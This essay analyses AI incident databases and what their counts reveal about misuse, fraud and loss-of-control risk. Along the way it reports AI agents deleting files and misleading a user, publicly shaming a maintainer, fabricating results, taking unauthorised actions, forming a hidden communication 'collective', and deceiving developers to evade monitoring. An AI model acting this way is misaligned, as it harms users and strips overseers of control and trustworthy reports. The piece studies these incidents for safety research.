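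In their main result, Giudici and colleagues rank environmental, infrastructure, property and physical harm highest for "concentration", a second measure that shows how unevenly the records are spread across the five severity levels. The measure is high if nearly every record sits at level 1, and environmental harm leads the ranking because it has so few severe cases. Giudici and colleagues say that a high value doesn't imply greater severity or prevalence, but a hurried reader who sees only the abstract could think it does.

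The number of recorded incidents with moderate or high severity scores in several types of harm nevertheless almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* dashboard. Malicious actors account for a growing share of these incidents. A deepfake scam can score on financial loss, malicious content and privacy at once, so the number can rise without any incident being close to catastrophic.

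A breakdown of the most severe records by subdomain would be more useful. Giudici and colleagues don't provide one, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative has an interactive chart showing the subdomains of incidents that scored 4 or 5. Running the chart for physical harm alone would also help.

The results will overlap only partly with the narrow grouping. The Lion Air crash scored 4 for physical harm but belongs to 7.3. An AI-assisted extortion attempt belongs to 4.2 but may have cost one company very little. Only records that meet both conditions, such as a 4.2 label and a physical harm score of at least 4, would be cases where catastrophic kinds of misuse had already done large-scale harm.

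### The same categories in other databases

Two studies have applied MIT's subdomains to much larger collections. The first, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. The team merged the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository, which collects AI incidents and controversies, and a news monitor run by the OECD. Removing duplicates left 9,001 incidents, about two thirds of them from the OECD's monitor. A language model assigned each incident to one subdomain.

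The shares are broadly similar. Domain 4 has 3,828 incidents, or 43%, compared with 38% in the Tracker, and domain 7 has 13%, compared with 21%. The large share of misuse is therefore unlikely to come only from the AIID's editors or the Tracker's model.

Systemic risk is more common in the detailed figures from Allmendinger and colleagues than in the Tracker. Their figures cover 1,901 incidents that they could match to companies listed in the US, including 40 in 6.1, on concentrated power. Among the incidents whose type of risk the company had not disclosed beforehand, there were also 68 in 6.2, on employment, and 50 in 6.3, on the devaluation of human work. Domain 6 therefore has at least 158 incidents, or 8% of the matched set, compared with 24 in the whole Tracker. Another 65 fall in 3.2, where the subtraction gave a maximum of about four.

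Restricting the set to listed companies inflates these shares, because scams by unknown criminals drop out and domain 4 shrinks from 43% to 8%. But the number of incidents is also much higher, which the restriction can't explain. Even if none of the other 7,100 incidents belonged in domain 6, its share of the full collection would be 1.8%, slightly above the Tracker's, and the true share is very likely higher. In one incident from this collection, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The incident has a date and identifiable victims, but much of the damage is to press freedom.

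However, most of those 158 incidents concern jobs and creative work. The 40 on concentrated power, about 2% of the matched set, are a better guide to catastrophic systemic risk.

For loss of control, the team's coding rules matter more than its totals, because a low count in 7.1 or 7.2 would partly reflect those rules. The rules define 7.1 as a system acting against its operators' or users' intent "in pursuit of an objective". But they assign wrong actions to 7.3 and give "an agent deleting files" as an example, so Replit's agent belongs in 7.3 almost by definition. Coders also had to record harm that had occurred rather than harm that was only feared, which leaves few incidents that can qualify for 7.2. Allmendinger and colleagues have released all their labels, so readers can count 7.1, 7.2 and 4.2 themselves and check each case against its supporting quotation.

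The second collection gives a very different figure for 4.2. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search hundreds of millions of news articles, mostly in English and Chinese, and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. It puts 4.2 at 18.2%, compared with 19.8% for 7.3 and 11.8% for 4.3. If these are shares of incidents, 4.2 has nearly 9,900 of them.

That is about thirty times the share in the AIID's older set, and several differences contribute to the gap. RiskNet allows more than one domain label per incident, so an incident labelled as fraud can also count under 4.2. Its sources also differ, with about two thirds of the reports coming from a commercial collection of negative news about AI in China. Its method for grouping reports tends to split one event into several incidents. In a test with 351 known incidents, it produced 476.

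The labels are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of correct labels it finds. The model they used for the full collection scored 0.58 on subdomains overall and 0.37 when every subdomain counted equally, which suggests that it does poorly on rare ones.

RiskNet is therefore poor evidence that nearly a fifth of AI incidents involve cyberattacks or weapons. But it gives some reason to doubt that the true share in the news is as low as 0.6%, because it draws on a much wider range of reporting and could well include attacks that nobody submitted to the AIID. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen incidents from RiskNet's 4.2 category would show how many belong there.

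## What the counts can and cannot show about catastrophic risk

Loss of control and dangerous misuse barely appear in the AIID, while fraud makes up a large share of it. The counts alone don't establish that loss of control is unlikely, that misuse is growing, or that the few recorded incidents are early warnings of something worse, although the case for growing misuse is fairly good.

### Whether few records mean a low risk

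The argument that catastrophic risk is low starts from a mismatch between what researchers warn about and what journalists report. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 AIID incidents with the 967 risks then in the AI Risk Repository and with the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models. The study found that the governance, societal and human-agency risks that researchers emphasise account for fewer than 15% of incidents. That figure appears to include privacy, at 8%, and without it the share is about 6%. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents, but researchers and developers both paid them little attention.

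The mismatch is just as clear in the categories closest to catastrophic risk. The table compares the Repository's 2025 figures, from Slattery and colleagues, with shares of AIID records. The shares come from the older set of 988 records, except the share for domain 6, which comes from the June 2026 data.

| Category | Share of listed risks | Share of frameworks that mention it | Share of AIID records |
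|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 48% | Under 1% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons, mass harm | 5% | 57% | About 0.6% |
| Domain 6 Socioeconomic and environmental | 19% | 76% | 1.6% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, targeted manipulation | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% | 26% |

Rao and colleagues think researchers may have misjudged how much malicious use and misinformation matter, and call these risks "blind spots". But they consider the emphasis on harm to society "forward-looking", because such harm develops slowly and is hard to trace, so journalists are less likely to report it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that journalists are also less likely to report loss of control, because news coverage favours deaths and human stories, and there is usually neither when an AI agent gets around a restriction on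 someone's computer.

The incident records miss some real effects, such as environmental harm. Data centres use energy, and 38% of the frameworks mention environmental harm, but only one incident in the Tracker scored above negligible for it.

The mismatch also isn't a failed prediction, because a list of risks isn't a forecast. Someone who lists plagiarism and engineered pandemics once each doesn't expect equal numbers of them. The survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier did ask for forecasts. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 risk areas at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, so a few years without a catastrophe in any one area would be unsurprising. (Across all 18 areas the forecasts are easier to test. If the risks were independent,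 the chance of a year with no catastrophe at all would be about 68%, and several quiet years would count against the experts. The areas overlap, so the chance is really somewhat higher.)

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that none of the 1,498 records in the June 2026 data was a catastrophe, leaving aside the ten implausible financial scores. Let p be the chance that any one recorded incident is catastrophic. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

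(1 − p)^1498 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,498, or about 1 in 500

This bound rules out very little. The AIID added 148 records from May to July 2026, a pace of about 590 a year. At that pace, a rate of 1 in 500 would mean more than one catastrophe a year. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in 1,498 incidents would still be about 86%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 incidents without a catastrophe, and the AIID would need nearly 50 more years to record that many at its current pace.

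The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent and that their rate is constant, and both assumptions are doubtful. Millions of people may use the same model, so one flaw can cause many incidents. If the 1,498 records represented only 150 independent events, the upper bound would be 1 in 50.

The rate has probably changed because the systems have changed. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the AIID's most frequently cited systems before 2023 included autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. Years without a catastrophe from facial recognition are very weak evidence about agents that can run commands and spend money. Only 11 of the 148 records from May to July 2026 fell under the theme covering AI agents and cybersecurity, and 11 incidents without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about one in four. Shaffer Shane and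 colleagues add that the damage depends on what people entrust to agents. An agent that ignores an instruction can do far more harm when it runs a power grid than when it manages an inbox.

### What never becomes a record

The AIID relies on news coverage, which leaves a lot out. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Booth that all the reporting worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people experiencing AI harms. Only some of that reporting reaches the database.

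The most serious gap in the loss-of-control counts is near misses inside AI companies. Gomez and colleagues point out that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI, so the public mostly learns of near misses when a company chooses to disclose them. For example, OpenAI disclosed that around 700 AI systems on its platform had formed an informal "collective" that communicated through an improvised message board, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

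California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
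- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under the conditions described earlier.

Only SB 53's deception clause applies before any harm has occurred. An agent that escaped its developer's control without injuring or deceiving anyone would not qualify. The Replit agent would not qualify either, because it misled a user, not its developer. The law also doesn't require public disclosure, so even a reported incident might never reach the AIID.

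Slow harms are rarely recorded as incidents either. Gomez and colleagues call them "standing conditions", meaning continuous, mild harms across a large population with no clear beginning. They cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, which found severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Such disempowerment is close to subdomain 5.2, loss of human agency, and even at a low rate it could affect many people because so many use chatbots.

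### Loss-of-control cases from social media

The Loss of Control Observatory avoids some of these problems by collecting cases directly from users. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Simon Mylius, who built the Tracker's classification tool, helped develop the method.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI alongside suspicious behaviour or an alarmed reaction, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. One language model discarded 95% of them, and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Posts had to score at least 5 to be kept, which required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that a mundane error was less likely to explain. After the team removed experiments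 and merged duplicates, 698 incidents remained.

The AIID requires an alleged harm or near harm, whereas the Observatory also counts harmless behaviour if the AI system acted against people's intentions or concealed something from them. But the Observatory generally requires direct evidence of what the system did, while the AIID can accept an allegation in a news story.

By August 2026 the Observatory had recorded 1,664 incidents, according to a blog post, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. That is more than the 1,600 incidents of all kinds that the Tracker has classified, of which probably no more than about ten belong to 7.1. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of their cases. Loss-of-control incidents, at least as the Observatory defines them, are therefore rare in the AIID but not in general.

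The Observatory's total depends heavily on its threshold. Of the first 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more, the level at which the evidence should concern a sceptical expert. None scored 9. The scoring seems fairly consistent. On a test set of 52 posts, kappa was 0.70 between two human reviewers and 0.77 between the model and the reviewers' consensus.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore doesn't fully explain the increase. But greater use of AI agents could explain much of it, because developers released several popular coding agents and OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, during those months.

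Later figures are harder to interpret. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) describes July 2026 as a record, with more than 300 incidents. The blog post gives the exact number as 306, slightly below the 319 in the month to 12 March, so either July was not a record or the Observatory has changed how it counts. The OECD's incident monitor logged all of July's cases as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

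The Observatory also provides the best evidence that loss of control has not been catastrophic so far. A search designed to find loss-of-control incidents turned up deleted databases, fabricated results and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service. The most serious case was a lawsuit linking a chatbot to a murder-suicide. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. This is better evidence than the fact that the AIID contains almost no such cases, but it comes from one platform, and professionals often can't post about failures at work.

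### Whether misuse is growing

Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022. Total incidents grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton attributes part of this growth to greater media scrutiny. Even if media scrutiny explained all of the overall growth, which is between two- and threefold, malicious incidents would still have risen roughly threefold for other reasons. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the proportion of intentional incidents increased every year from 2021 to 2025.

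However, a rising count can have several causes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, whose authors include people from the Tracker, the Repository and the AIID, separates three of them. Their relationship is roughly:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that enters the database

The framework's main example is about Americans who seek support from chatbots for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The team wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in these conversations. The AIID had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which looks like a sixfold increase.

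To estimate use, the team took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that percentage to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that about 60% of the responses were bad until July 2025, and that this fell to 8% by the end of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
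|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Total harm therefore rose, although the risk per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. The estimates rely on one company's figures about its own product, and the team's simulation gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. Still, the example shows that records can rise steeply while systems become safer.

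The method mostly fails for misuse. Attackers don't announce that they are using AI, and failed attacks go unreported, so the amount of malicious use is unknown. The framework classifies the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams as "unclassifiable". Usage data from AI companies would only partly help because, according to Booth, the AI developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023.

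For victims, the total amount of AI-enabled fraud matters more than the rate. The records make it very likely that this total is growing, even if they can't show whether AI use in general is becoming more malicious. The records are much weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse. A scam needs a cheap tool and plenty of targets, while a biological weapon needs rare skills and materials, so the number of scams is a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack.

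The connection with cyberattacks is closer, because criminals can profit from them. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that it had intercepted a large-scale attack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. Mylius told Booth that he expected many more cyberattacks very soon, with significant combined financial losses.

### Whether the rare records are early warnings

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare minor loss-of-control incidents to near misses in aviation, which can reveal a problem before a crash. In their highest-scoring case, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for this.

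The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns this idea into a five-level warning scale. At Level 0 there are no signs of loss of control anywhere, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute assigned Level 2 to a group of incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions against real systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute were among the organisations that reported them.

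One weakness of the aviation comparison is that when two planes pass too close together, investigators know exactly what accident they avoided, but nobody has a comparably clear account of how a deleted inbox leads to a catastrophe. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more severe harms they found could come from models misunderstanding instructions rather than pursuing hidden goals. If so, such incidents might become rarer as models improve. They suggest tracking whether the proportion of incidents that look strategic rises as models become more capable, which would strengthen the case that today's incidents are precursors. If the proportion falls instead, that would suggest that most were ordinary errors.

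Even when the counts are unreliable, one well-documented incident is enough to show that a behaviour seen in experiments also occurs in real use, and engineers can then fix the permission or safeguard that failed. Reading the records in 7.1 is therefore more useful than counting them. The cyberattacks in 4.2 are more directly linked to catastrophe, because a small ransomware attack works in much the same way as a large one.

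### Whether categories of possible risks suit past events

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether taxonomies of possible risks can be adapted to classify incidents. Mylius argues that applying one taxonomy to databases with incompatible categories lets researchers combine the databases and look for patterns in a larger sample. The comparison by Rao and colleagues depended on such shared categories. A taxonomy of possible risks also has categories for events that have never happened, while one based only on past incidents might have to put the first case of a new danger under "other".

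The strongest objection is that a category can be empty for different reasons. Subdomain 6.5, governance failure, might have few records because governments are coping well, or because governance failures rarely take the form of an incident. Reports also rarely establish what goal a system was pursuing, as with the Replit agent.

The taxonomy suits categories with visible events, such as fraud and cyberattacks, but works badly for 6.4, 6.5 and 7.2, which describe conditions or abilities. Subdomain 7.1 falls in between, and an approach like the Observatory's could improve it. Coders could record whether the system went against its instructions and whether it concealed this, since a transcript can often show both. They could rate the strength of the evidence separately, and would not have to decide what the system was trying to achieve.
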